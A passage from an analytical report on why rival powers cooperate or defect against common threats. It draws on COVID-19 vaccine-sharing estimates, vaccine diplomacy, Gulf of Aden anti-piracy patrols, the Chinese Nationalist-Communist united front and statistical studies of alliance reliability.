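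In *The Impact of the Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign on All-Cause Mortality*, Agrawal, Sood and Whaley (2023) used weekly records from 43 countries, rather than a simulation of the virus's spread, to measure how excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) changed as vaccination rose. The first doses saved the most lives because they went mainly to the old and sick. Once 80 percent of people had been vaccinated, another dose prevented only about a tenth as many deaths as one at the start. Moving doses from countries with high coverage to countries with low coverage would therefore have saved lives. Applying the results to 141 countries, they estimate that vaccines averted 2.36 million deaths by the end of August 2021, and that equal distribution would have averted about 670,000 more.

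This estimate is based on death records, but nearly a hundred countries lack good ones, so it relies on the assumption that vaccines worked much the same way there as elsewhere. Many of those countries have young populations, in which COVID-19 killed a smaller share of the people it infected, so the estimated gain from sharing may be too high.

Gavi's figure of 2.7 million deaths averted is instead an estimate of how many deaths the doses that COVAX actually delivered had prevented in the 92 poorer countries by the end of 2022. COVAX commissioned the estimate from researchers at Imperial College London. Only 857,000 of the averted deaths were in 2021.

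| Source | What it compares | Countries | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Equal sharing with what happened | 152 | To end of 2021 | 1.3 million fewer deaths |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Equal sharing with what happened | 141, without China | To August 2021 | 670,000 fewer deaths |
| Gavi | COVAX's doses with no such doses | 92 | To end of 2022 | 2.7 million deaths averted |

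The first two results are closer than they look because Moore and colleagues cover four more months. They also count only deaths caused directly by COVID-19, while Agrawal and colleagues count excess deaths from every cause. Gavi's figure measures what COVAX achieved, so adding it to the other results or subtracting them from it would be a mistake. It probably overstates COVAX's contribution, because some countries would have found other doses without COVAX.

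The methods' estimates differ much more for the overall effect of vaccines. Watson and colleagues estimate that vaccines averted 19.8 million deaths in their first year, more than eight times the figure that Agrawal and colleagues give for a somewhat shorter period. One reason is that Watson and colleagues assume people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, when many people would have stayed at home as deaths mounted.

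All the estimates of the effects of sharing also assume that every delivered dose was given to someone. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out hesitancy and delivery problems, and the evaluation of COVAX shows how serious these problems were. Even so, it seems unlikely that unequal distribution caused far fewer than several hundred thousand deaths.

*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* gives a larger figure. It models 20 poorer countries and concludes that more than half of the deaths there in the first months of vaccination could have been avoided if those countries had vaccinated as fast as rich ones. But that would have required many more doses. With earlier access to the same number of doses, they could have avoided between 6 and 50 percent of the deaths, depending on the country.

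### The quarrel over where the virus came from

The virus first appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in late 2019. In March 2020 Chinese officials suggested, without evidence, that an American soldier had brought it there or that it had come from a US Army laboratory in Maryland. President Trump began calling it the "China virus".

The quarrel soon damaged the WHO. During the smallpox campaign it had served both superpowers as an intermediary, but Trump now accused it of covering up for China. He stopped American payments in April 2020 and gave notice in July that the United States would leave. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office.

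In early 2021 a team of Chinese and foreign scientists studying the pandemic's origin in Wuhan called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. The WHO's director-general said that the team had struggled to get raw data and that the question needed more work. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group reported that most of the available evidence pointed to natural spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied information the group had requested.

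Knowing the origin of COVID-19 would help every country, including China, prevent another pandemic. But the records needed to establish the origin might also show that Chinese officials or scientists were to blame for millions of deaths. The Chinese government therefore had a strong reason to withhold them, even if it wanted to cooperate on everything else, and American accusations made that reason stronger.

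### Vaccine diplomacy

In September 2020 the Trump administration refused to join COVAX, saying that it would not let the WHO and China constrain it. China joined the following month, while Russia stayed out. The United States joined in January 2021, under Biden, and soon pledged $4 billion, more than any other donor.

Chinese and Russian manufacturers also wanted COVAX to buy their vaccines. Scholz and colleagues report that three Chinese companies applied in January 2021 and Russia's sovereign wealth fund applied in March. COVAX could buy only vaccines that the WHO had approved. It signed contracts with two of the Chinese companies, Sinopharm and Sinovac, in July, but the WHO never approved Russia's Sputnik V. In the second half of 2021, COVAX was delivering both Chinese doses and doses donated by the United States. The Chinese and US governments didn't have to deal with each other, and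 each could still claim credit for its own vaccines.

Both powers sent far more vaccine abroad than they had in early 2021, but they also used the doses to win friends. Some people interviewed by Scholz and colleagues said China, Russia and India had pressed their manufacturers to stay away from COVAX so that the three governments could choose who got the doses.

In July 2020 President Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines said he had pleaded with Xi Jinping for early access to a Chinese vaccine. In the same speech he said the Philippines would not confront China over the South China Sea, where both countries claim territory. Days later China's foreign minister promised the Philippines priority. Sinovac's vaccine arrived in March 2021 and remained the main one available there for about a year.

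### The American campaign against Sinovac

The US military had meanwhile been trying to make Filipinos distrust Chinese vaccines. Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) describes a covert operation that ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reporters found at least 300 accounts on X, then called Twitter, that posed as Filipinos, most of them created in the summer of 2020. The accounts posted claims that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines were fake or dangerous.

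Another part of the operation targeted Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East with the claim that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin, which Islamic law forbids. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products, and many Muslim authorities said a vaccine that did contain them would still be permissible.

At least six senior American diplomats objected to the military's covert campaign to disparage Chinese vaccines, but a secret order of 2019 had allowed the military to run such operations against China and Russia without the State Department's approval. One officer involved told Reuters that "we weren't looking at this from a public health perspective". Another said that the United States had done badly at sharing vaccines, so all it could do was disparage China's. Facebook warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that it had identified the campaign's accounts. The Biden White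 House banned the campaign in the spring of 2021, several months after joining COVAX. A senior defence official later acknowledged the campaign, and the Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee took up the matter in June 2024 (*Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations*, 2024).

Nobody knows whether the campaign caused any deaths. In June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, and Duterte threatened to jail those who refused. But vaccines were scarce there too, and many Filipinos had distrusted them since a scare over a dengue vaccine several years earlier. The fake accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw their posts.

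The campaign shows what rivalry can do more clearly than the hoarding does. A government that hoards doses at least protects its own people. The Pentagon did not protect Americans by discouraging Filipinos from using a vaccine when the United States was not offering them another. China and Russia behaved badly too. In April 2021 the EU's diplomatic service accused their state media of undermining trust in Western vaccines.

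The rivalry also continued after the vaccine shortage ended. When China abandoned its strict controls in December 2022 and infections soared, the United States offered to send American vaccines, which protected people better than the Chinese ones. China declined, although by then it could have accepted without depriving anyone else of vaccines. Accepting would have meant admitting that a rival's product was better.

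### The case for putting citizens first

Governments that bought early had a reasonable defence. Their taxpayers had funded the research and taken the risk that it would fail, and their voters could vote them out if people died at home while vaccine went abroad. Most people think a government owes more to its citizens than to strangers, just as parents owe more to their own children.

At least for 2021, the models do not support the popular argument that "no one is safe until everyone is safe", which suggests that sharing vaccines would have served rich countries' own interests. In the simulation by Moore and colleagues, full sharing raised deaths in rich countries unless those countries kept restrictions for longer. *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations* models a country that makes a vaccine and a neighbour of similar size that does not. It finds that the producer minimises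 its own deaths by reducing travel and keeping every dose until it has vaccinated its whole population. Travellers bring in some infections from the unvaccinated neighbour, but too few to change the result.

A better reply is that a government's duty to its citizens has limits. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his colleagues proposed in 2021 that a government could keep enough vaccine to bring deaths down to the level of a bad flu season, but should share the rest. This would have let rich countries protect their old people first. In the simulation by Moore and colleagues, sharing produced large gains even when rich countries began it only after offering vaccine to everyone over 65. Waiting until they had offered it to everyone over 40 lost most of the benefit, because by then the virus had spread widely in poor countries.

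Agrawal and colleagues calculated that equal sharing would have saved more lives than national priority, but that the total value of the lives saved would have fallen from $6.5 trillion to $4.7 trillion. The total would have fallen because they valued each life by what people in that country would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which ranged from $60,000 in Afghanistan to $9.4 million in Switzerland. The result helps explain why a market sent vaccine to rich countries first, but it is a poor guide to where the vaccine should have gone, a question Agrawal and colleagues leave to ethicists and economists.

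The other defence is that national spending created vaccines sooner. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, paid for factories to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Developing a vaccine was a best-shot task, in which one country's effort could eventually help everyone. CEPI's *100 days to save eight million lives* (2024) cites modelling by Imperial College London which found that having vaccines within 100 days of the virus's emergence could have saved more than eight million people. If American voters would pay for Warp Speed only on condition that Americans were vaccinated first, putting Americans first may have saved more lives abroad than equal sharing would have.

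The money would have sped up production even without the condition that the countries providing it get doses first. Manufacturers needed guaranteed orders, and would have built the same factories if some of those orders had been for Kenya. Shared money could also create supply, as when Gavi and the Gates Foundation helped the Serum Institute expand, but COVAX could not make India export the doses.

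Early investment also does not explain why governments kept so much vaccine. Ordering several vaccines was sensible in 2020, when nobody knew which would work. By the middle of 2021, governments knew which ones worked and could have given up their places in the queue for the others.

### Have governments promised to do better?

In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. In the committee vote, 124 countries were in favour, none were against, and 11 abstained. China voted for it, Russia abstained, and the United States did not take part.

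Under the agreement, manufacturers that joined the WHO's scheme would reserve for it 20 percent of the vaccines, tests and treatments they produced during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at affordable prices. In return, they would get quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. A country that found a new virus would have a reason to report it, because it could expect some of the resulting vaccine.

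Governments adopted the main text of the agreement before writing the annex that would set the rules of this exchange, and gave themselves until May 2026 to finish it. Poorer countries wanted binding contracts guaranteeing them a share of the products, while several richer countries with large drug industries worried that heavy obligations would slow research or keep companies away. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it.

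Even if it were in force, the WHO Pandemic Agreement would not prevent a repeat of what happened in 2021. It asks governments to keep emergency trade restrictions limited and temporary, but it does not forbid export bans or give the WHO power to punish anyone. A manufacturer could promise the WHO a fifth of its doses, and its own government could still block their export. In its shorter summary of the evaluation, RTI International advises that any future scheme should assume rich countries will again meet their own needs by other means.

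On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating its pandemic agreement. He cited the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and complained that China paid it much less than the United States did. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The United States did the most to speed up vaccines in 2020, but it would have no obligation under the agreement to share vaccines in another pandemic.

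## Comparing the cases: what separated lasting cooperation from defection

COVID-19 threatened the United States and China far more than smallpox had threatened the Cold War superpowers. Yet the United States and China mostly worked separately on vaccines, and sometimes against each other, while the superpowers finished their joint campaign to eradicate smallpox. Something other than the size of the danger must explain the difference.

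The table sets eight possible explanations against the four main cases. A good explanation should hold where rivals kept helping each other but not where they refused or stopped. Some cells have two answers because the same partners shared one thing and withheld another.

| | War against Germany | Smallpox | Terrorism | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How cooperation went* | *Lasted until victory* | *Lasted until eradication* | *Warnings lasted, larger plans collapsed* | *Mostly failed* |
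| Was the threat grave for the rivals? | Yes | No | Moderately | Yes |
| Did it strike them all at once? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Did each gain from its own contribution? | Yes | Yes | A little | Not from giving doses away |
| Did helping expose secrets? | Supplies no, codes and bases yes | Hardly | Warnings a little, a joint centre yes | Doses no, records of the virus's origin yes |
| Was protection scarce? | Partly | No | No | Yes, in 2021 |
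| Was there an intermediary? | No | WHO | No | COVAX |
| Could each see what the other did? | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Mostly |
| Did each fear the other's gain? | Trucks a little, the bomb greatly | No | Warnings no, a joint centre yes | Yes, as influence abroad |

### The size and timing of the threat

The gravity of the threat does not explain why cooperation lasted against smallpox, which posed little danger to the superpowers, or why the great danger of COVID-19 did not produce cooperation. Even the war against Germany only partly supports this explanation. Germany was already dangerous in the summer of 1939, when talks on an alliance against it failed. By late June 1941 it was at war with both Britain and the Soviet Union, so neither could still hope to leave the fighting to the other.

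Rivals seem to spend more when the danger is greater. The United States spent vast sums on Lend-Lease, while donors gave the smallpox campaign very little.

A threat that strikes all rivals at once can make cooperation harder, even though none of them can hope to escape it, because they all need the same supplies. COVID-19 reached almost every country within months, so they all wanted the same vaccine doses at the same time. India exported vaccine until its own wave of infections arrived, and then stopped. When a threat strikes one country first, those still safe have supplies to spare, as the neutral United States did in 1941.

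### What the giver got out of it

Wartime aid and smallpox eradication both benefited the giver. Soviet soldiers with American trucks fought an enemy that the Americans would otherwise have had to fight themselves, and the United States recovered its spending on smallpox many times over. The warnings to Russia fit this pattern less well, because they brought Washington little beyond some protection for Americans in Moscow, but they also required very little of it. Cooperation seems to depend on whether a government itself gains more than it gives up.

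That rules out the more hopeful idea that rivals will contribute whenever the benefit to everyone is large enough. Equal sharing of vaccines would probably have saved hundreds of thousands of lives, but governments kept their doses. Even a benefit to the giver doesn't guarantee a contribution, as the slow funding of the smallpox campaign showed.

Scarcity explains the hoarding of 2021, but not the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines or China's refusal of American ones after the shortage had ended. It also did not prevent Lend-Lease. The United States opened the supply route through Iran even though this took resources from its own build-up for invading France. Trucks sent to the Red Army still helped to protect Americans, whereas vaccinating people in Manila did almost nothing for people in Ohio. Scarcity increases what a country must give up to help a rival, so it is better treated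 as part of that sacrifice than as a separate explanation.

### Secrets, intermediaries and visible effort

During the Second World War, the allies exchanged supplies much more freely than codebreaking methods, which suggests that rivals help where helping reveals little. Vaccine doses are the exception, since governments did not share them freely even though giving one away reveals nothing. Secrecy also limits how rivals help each other more than what they help with. Churchill sent Stalin some of Britain's most secret intelligence after disguising where it came from, and the CIA did much the same for Putin.

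Rivals can cooperate without an intermediary, as the wartime allies did, and as the Americans and Russians did when they exchanged warnings about terrorists. Having an intermediary doesn't guarantee cooperation, since rich countries bypassed COVAX. Still, the WHO and COVAX may have helped by sparing governments a direct deal that critics at home would have attacked.

Whether each side could see the other's effort does not explain two of the cases. Anyone could count the vaccine doses that rich countries bought in 2021, but this did not stop them from buying. Washington sent terrorism warnings for years, although a government that receives such a warning can seldom check it, because it asked for nothing in return. Poor visibility does more damage when one side's effort depends on the other's, as Stalin's suspicions about the delayed landing in France showed.

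### Fear of what the partner will do later

The best explanation is rivals' fear that a partner's gains will endanger them. It accounts for the secrecy about the atomic bomb, the Soviet refusal to let American aircraft supply Warsaw, the collapse of the joint centre in Syria and the Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac. It also explains what rivals did share, since smallpox vaccine could not shift the balance of power and warning Russia of an attack on concertgoers does not make it stronger against NATO.

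This explanation has two weaknesses. First, Britain, the European Union and Australia quarrelled over vaccines without fearing each other, so scarcity can cause defection without rivalry. Second, wartime aid carried risks for the giver. The trucks that moved the Red Army against Germany also moved it into eastern Europe, where it stayed. Roosevelt sent them because Germany worried him more than the Soviet Union did. A grave threat may therefore help cooperation after all, by persuading governments to accept a risk from their partner that they would otherwise refuse.

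CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), the study of early nuclear cooperation, reached a similar view about relative gains from different cases.

Two explanations remain. Rivals keep cooperating when each gains more from it than it gives up, and when the help does not leave the partner much more dangerous afterwards.

### What a historian and a policy study conclude

In *Cooperation amidst Great Power Rivalry* (2023), the American historian Melvyn Leffler traces how presidents from Truman to Reagan dealt with the Soviet Union. He lists a dozen agreements between 1955 and 1987 and attributes them to self-interest. In his account, the two powers learned each other's limits largely through confrontation. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders never again tried to place nuclear weapons so close to the United States, and Kennedy secretly withdrew American missiles from Turkey.

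Some of this cooperation was directed against third parties. Kennedy said the main purpose of the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests was "to halt or delay" a Chinese bomb, and Khrushchev agreed that they had a common interest in stopping it, but China tested one the next year. Both superpowers also preferred a divided Germany, though neither could admit it in public. Nixon signed limits on nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972 after concluding that Congress would not pay for a longer arms race. Leffler comments that it made sense to cooperate when competitive gains were unlikely and the other side might want an agreement just as much. This fits the idea that rivals cooperate where neither expects to get ahead.

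He draws four lessons for the United States and China. The two countries should keep competition within bounds, restrain their ideological hostility and treat cooperation as an essential part of national security. The fourth lesson is that cooperation can help a country win. Détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, brought Western loans that the communist governments of eastern Europe came to depend on. When Moscow could no longer support these governments in the 1980s, the debts helped bring them down.

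Leffler thinks this last lesson "should generate optimism". It may do so in Washington, but a Chinese government that learned it would have good reason to distrust the next American offer, as we would expect if states fear a partner's gain.

His examples also have limited bearing on shared threats, because most of the agreements dealt with the superpowers' own weapons. Leffler says that climate change, pandemics, cyberattacks and artificial intelligence are arguably far graver dangers than the United States and China pose to each other. He may be right, but the record on COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that a grave threat alone will make the two countries cooperate.

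*Advancing U.S.-China Coordination amid Strategic Competition*, a January 2025 playbook by CSIS and the Brookings Institution, is more practical. It draws on Leffler's essay, the CSIS study of smallpox, and two studies of American and Chinese work against HIV in the early 2000s and Ebola in 2014. The project also held a four-day unofficial meeting in Italy on farming and climate.

Like Leffler, the playbook names self-interest as the first condition for cooperation. China became more willing to work with American health experts after the SARS epidemic exposed the weakness of its health system, and American researchers obtained data on HIV that they could hardly have collected at home. The playbook adds two other conditions. Leaders must publicly back the work, because in a hostile climate officials will not risk looking weak. The two countries also need a venue that belongs to neither, since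 each wants to lead its own projects and dislikes paying for the other's.

Its main example of leaders' backing is US-Chinese cooperation against the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that drug gangs make from Chinese chemicals. Biden and Xi agreed to cooperate in November 2023 and reviewed the results a year later. American deaths from fentanyl fell over that period, and CSIS credits the process with saving lives, though the decline may have had other causes.

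All four historical studies in the playbook are about cooperation that happened, so they cannot show whether failed attempts had the same advantages. COVAX suggests that some did. By 2021 it had Biden's backing and both the US and China as members, but it still fell short of its goals.

### Convoys in the Gulf of Aden

The two surviving explanations are not based on the patrols against Somali pirates, so the patrols offer a small test of them. Pirate attacks on merchant ships off Somalia rose sharply in 2008. The United States, NATO and the European Union each led a naval force in response, while China, India, Iran, Japan, Malaysia and Russia sent warships that stayed under their own command. *No Substitute for Experience* (Erickson and Strange, 2013), a study for the US Naval War College, counts 37 Chinese warships in the first four years. They protected more than 5,000 merchant vessels,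 about half of them foreign.

Merchant ships crossed the gulf through a marked corridor. The multinational forces spaced their warships along it, while several of the independent navies escorted convoys. At first the Chinese, Indian and Japanese convoys often left within a few hours of each other, so no escort was available for much of the day.

In early 2012 China, India and Japan agreed on a common timetable (Combined Maritime Forces, *40th SHADE conference held in Bahrain with the need for vigilance*, 2017). One country set the schedule for three months as the "reference nation", and the others fitted their convoys around it. The job then passed to the next country (Observer Research Foundation, 2016). In the first three months they coordinated 29 escorts, with China and India handling ten each and Japan nine. South Korea joined later that year.

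They arranged this through SHADE (Shared Awareness and Deconfliction), a regular meeting in Bahrain that the Western forces had set up in December 2008. SHADE could not give orders to any navy. China moved its convoy route by five miles to avoid duplicating the American-led patrols, but it did not have to accept an American commander.

Communication was harder because the American-led force used an encrypted network, and China and Russia were unlikely to let the United States install its equipment on their warships. Open radio was available, but pirates could listen to it. The navies settled on Mercury, an online chat system that Policy Forum (2015) compares to Facebook Messenger. A captain could use it to report a suspicious boat without revealing how his ship communicated with its headquarters.

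There were still disputes. China lobbied to chair SHADE and failed, partly because the rules required the chair to supply ships for the corridor's patrol sectors. The European force could not persuade the Chinese to adopt compatible methods of refuelling at sea. But in September 2012 a Chinese frigate put off a supply stop and spent 20 hours helping an American container ship with engine trouble.

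Pirates made 174 attacks in 2011, 35 in 2012 and two in 2014. Merchant crews had also learned to protect their ships better, so the navies were not responsible for all of the decline.

Policy Forum calls piracy a "Goldilocks problem", serious enough to get governments' attention but not so serious that they wanted to manage every detail from their capitals. Even at the worst point, pirates attacked less than 1 percent of ships passing through the region. Erickson and Strange add that pirates wanted money and had no political cause, so China could act against them without taking sides in another country's affairs.

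The case fits the idea that rivals contribute when they gain from their own effort. Theory predicts free riding in additive tasks such as patrolling, but each navy was protecting its own country's trade. China's navy also gained its first long experience of operating far from home.

That experience made China a stronger rival, which is a difficulty for the other surviving explanation. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Global Maritime Presence*, India worried about the submarines that China sent along with its antipiracy ships. India still coordinated convoys with China. Refusing to share a timetable would not have reduced the danger, because any country may sail in the Indian Ocean and India could not have kept the Chinese navy out.

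The arrangement also survived even as relations worsened elsewhere. In November 2016, more than two years after Russia seized Crimea, NATO, Russian, Chinese and American representatives attended the same SHADE conference (Naval Today, *Maritime security agencies hold counter-piracy talks in Bahrain*).

### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

China during the Second World War is a much harsher test. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and Mao Zedong's Communists had been fighting a civil war for almost a decade when, in December 1936, two of Chiang's generals kidnapped him to make him fight Japan instead. Japan began its full invasion the following summer. The Nationalists and Communists formed the Second United Front, one of the coalitions on MIRI's list.

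The American ambassador, Nelson Johnson, reported in 1937 that the Communists had put their main army under the government's command and had promised to give up class struggle and Communist propaganda, but in practice they kept control of their troops. Another telegram from Johnson shows that by 1940 the partners were bargaining over how many counties the Communists could run.

The New Fourth Army, a Communist force near the Yangtze River, was in one of the richest and most populous parts of China. In October 1940 Nationalist troops tried to take the town of Huangqiao from the Communists, and more than 10,000 of them died, according to The China Project's *The New Fourth Army Incident* (2021). Chiang then ordered all Communist forces to be north of the river by the end of the year. The army's commander replied that he would move once the government had sent overdue pay, winter uniforms and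 ammunition, according to a telegram that Johnson passed on to Washington.

A column of about 9,000 missed the deadline. In January 1941 Nationalist forces roughly ten times as large surrounded it in the mountains of southern Anhui and killed or captured about 7,000 in ten days. Lai (2013) gives a higher toll of about 9,000 killed.

Accounts differ on why Chiang attacked. The China Project cites the historian Gregor Benton, who thinks Chiang wanted the Communists away from Nanjing, his prewar capital, and hoped that fighting Japan in the north would wear them down. *The South Anhui Incident* (2011) describes the attack as partly retaliation for Communist victories further north. It also notes that the column's political leader, Xiang Ying, favoured closer cooperation with the Nationalists than other Communists did. Lai puts more blame on Stalin's suspicion of the West and on Mao, who launched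 limited attacks on the Nationalists and misjudged how Chiang would respond.

Later that month, Mao's *Order and Statement on the Southern Anhwei Incident* (1941) described the attack as part of a plot that would end with the Nationalists signing a peace treaty with Japan. Chiang never signed one, but the fear had some basis because Wang Jingwei, one of the most senior Nationalists, had gone over to the Japanese and was running a government for them in Nanjing.

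The alliance formally continued until Japan's defeat, but the partners did little together after 1941. The Nationalists kept a large army around the main Communist base in the northwest. Hurley (1945), another American ambassador, was still reporting clashes between the two sides that January.

Japan killed millions of Chinese and was a mortal threat to both Chiang's Nationalists and Mao's Communists. The threat led to a truce, and the two armies cooperated to some extent in 1937 and 1938. But Chiang called the Japanese "a disease of the skin" and the Communists "a disease of the heart", according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Second United Front* (2024). The United States and the Soviet Union could each keep governing their own country after defeating Germany. Chiang and Mao wanted to govern the same country, so any county, rifle or recruit that one gained was likely to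 be used against the other.

The war with Japan even helped one of the partners, the Chinese Communists. As the Japanese drove Nationalist officials out of the countryside, the Communists moved in behind the lines. In Academia Sinica's *Saturday, 18 January* (1941), an entry from a wartime diary, the writer wonders what the Communists could gain from a Japanese victory over the Nationalists. They would have gained nothing from a complete victory, but a partial one let them expand. Alexander, in *The Dixie Mission*, says that the territory they controlled grew from about 36,000 square miles in 1937 to 300,000, and its population from little more than a million to 90 million. Chiang could see that every year of war made his partner stronger.

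### How much six cases can show

Both new cases broadly fit the two remaining explanations, but this is weak support. If each outcome were simply success or failure, an explanation no better than a coin toss would get both cases right one time in four. The original comparison is even weaker support, because it tested eight explanations against only four cases. Even if all eight were no better than a coin toss and independent of each other, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would match all four outcomes. None matched perfectly, and both remaining explanations needed adjusting.

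The adjustments are themselves a problem. Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and answers such as "moderately" or "partly" leave room to favour a preferred theory. It is reasonable to argue that India could not have kept China's navy out by refusing to cooperate, but that argument is much easier to think of once one knows that India cooperated. The cases also overlap, since the United States took part in all four main ones and Russia or the Soviet Union in at least three.

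Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, because the partners and the threat stay the same. In 1943 the American government was sending Stalin trucks while hiding the atomic bomb project from him, so neither the size of the German threat nor the character of the two governments can explain the difference. But we can't tell from such comparisons whether a graver threat would have made the Americans share more.

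The two new cases don't settle that question either. Piracy was a minor threat, and the navies that fought it risked little by coordinating. Japan was a mortal threat to partners who expected to fight each other for control of China. A sceptic could conclude from them that rivals cooperate better when the danger is small. Of the six cases, only the war against Germany combines a mortal threat, partners who feared each other's future power, and cooperation that lasted until the threat was gone.

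## Statistical studies of allies and rivals

The four main cases, even with the Gulf of Aden patrols and China's wartime united front added, are too few to show how often partners let each other down or how often a common enemy turns rivals into friends. Political scientists have tried to measure both with datasets that cover alliances and wars since 1816. These datasets contain many more cases, but they reduce every relationship to a few categories, such as ally or enemy, and promise kept or broken.

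### How often allies keep their promises

The first estimates, from two studies in the 1980s, were that states joined their allies' wars only 27 and 23 percent of the time, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell were puzzled that governments would sign agreements that failed three times out of four.

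Part of the answer was that the earlier studies had blamed allies for breaking promises they never made. Some treaties only oblige their members to consult each other or stay neutral, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions. The United States, for example, limited its duties under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization to communist aggression, so it did not break that treaty by staying out when India and Pakistan fought in 1971. Leeds and her co-authors looked at wars between 1816 and 1944, worked out which promises applied in each war, and checked what the allies did. They found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time.

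That figure includes promises an ally could keep by doing nothing, such as neutrality. It also covers some very unfriendly partners, because agreements not to attack each other count as alliances. The 1939 pact between Germany and the Soviet Union counts, for example, and Germany broke it by invading. An average over close friends, wary partners and future enemies is weak evidence about rivals in particular.

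Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the count to 2003 and found a much lower rate. Allies kept their promises only 50 percent of the time, and only 41 percent under defence pacts, in which states promise to help a partner that is attacked. The added years explain much of the difference. Storm's figures for defence pacts imply that allies honoured about 36 of 59 activated promises before 1945, or 61 percent, but only 6 of 43 afterwards, or 14 percent.

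The newest estimate falls between the two. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) updated the data and tried several coding rules. They conclude that, over two centuries, states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war and violated about one-third. They also find that alliances were less reliable after 1945, especially those with many members.

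| Study | Period | Promises counted | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | All kinds that a war activated | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | All kinds that a war activated | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Defence pacts only | 41% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Alliances that a war invoked | About 67% |

### The strange record since 1945

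According to Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has kept none of its alliance promises since 1945. Storm examined each American case and found only five in which the United States owed military help to an ally.

Two of the five come from the short 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting the other. The 1971 war counts as another because Washington had a separate agreement with Pakistan. The last two are the crises of 1954–55 and 1958 over small islands that Taiwan's government held near the Chinese coast. In 1958 American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys, and the islands held out. The data still record 1958 as a broken promise, because an ally counts as joining a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. Yet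 most American treaties with a single ally oblige each side to "act to meet the common danger", without saying how.

Under this rule, a country that sent its ally as much aid as the United States sent the Soviet Union under Lend-Lease, but no soldiers, would be counted as having broken its word.

The data also leave out most of the violence since 1945, because they cover only wars between states. They exclude the one time NATO invoked its mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because al-Qaeda was not a state. They also exclude help in civil wars, although a study summarised by PoliSciData, a website about political science research, links defence pacts to troops and other aid for governments fighting rebels.

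Finally, one war can count as several cases, one for each alliance it activates. Chiba and colleagues attribute their low estimate for large alliances after 1945 to a few closely related cases. The 14 percent figure is therefore based on much less evidence than 43 independent tests would provide, and it is a poor reason to believe that allies have become three or four times less faithful.

### Promises that nobody tests

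An alliance enters these counts only if a war activates it. Storm calculates that war activated 53 percent of the defence alliances active before 1945, but only 19 percent of those active between 1945 and 2003. The counts therefore leave out alliances strong enough to deter every attack, which might have raised the average.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose members of 50 firm alliances would keep their promises 90 percent of the time, and members of 50 weak ones would keep theirs 30 percent of the time. If all 100 alliances were attacked, allies would keep 60 percent of their promises. But enemies prefer weak targets. If they attack 10 of the firm alliances and 30 of the weak ones, allies will keep 9 promises in each group, and researchers will observe a rate of 18 out of 40, or 45 percent.

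Some groups of countries may look more reliable than they are for a similar reason. Many scholars think democracies make more reliable allies, but Nieman and Gibler argue that the effectiveness of an alliance depends on its members' strategic situation and on their opportunities to break their word. A country whose allies are rarely attacked has few such opportunities, so a clean record is weak evidence that it is reliable. If Nieman and Gibler are right, the United States and China could be reliable partners without sharing any values, as long as their strategic situation favoured it.

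A different kind of selection pushes the estimates up. Governments usually avoid signing promises they expect to break, so the promises in the data are more likely to be kept than a random offer of help. The failed talks of 1939 between Britain, France and the Soviet Union were one of the most damaging failures of cooperation in history, but they produced no treaty, so there was no broken promise to count. The counts also exclude informal help, such as American supplies to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1941 or the CIA's warnings to Russia.

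Governments sometimes form alliances with partners whose reliability they doubt. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* argues that they protect themselves by spreading the risk over several allies. This is little use when only one other country can provide the help.

Governments break many of the promises they sign, even if they mean to keep most of them. Following earlier work by Leeds, Long argues in *A Winning Proposition?* that whether allies keep their promises depends on what has changed since the alliance began. Russian help in Afghanistan fits this account, since it shrank as the aims of Moscow and Washington diverged. An agreement between rivals might therefore be most dependable soon after they make it.

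Nobody knows whether the selection that lowers the estimates is stronger than the selection that raises them. The selection that raises them is probably the worse problem for studying how rivals respond to a common danger, because so many of the relevant failures occur before rivals sign any agreement.

### Leaving in the middle of a war

The counts record only whether an ally entered a war, so an ally that left early is still recorded as having honoured its promise. Russia, for example, fought beside France from 1914 but made a separate peace in 1918. Alex Weisiger's *Exiting the Coalition* (2016) examines the decision to abandon partners during a war.

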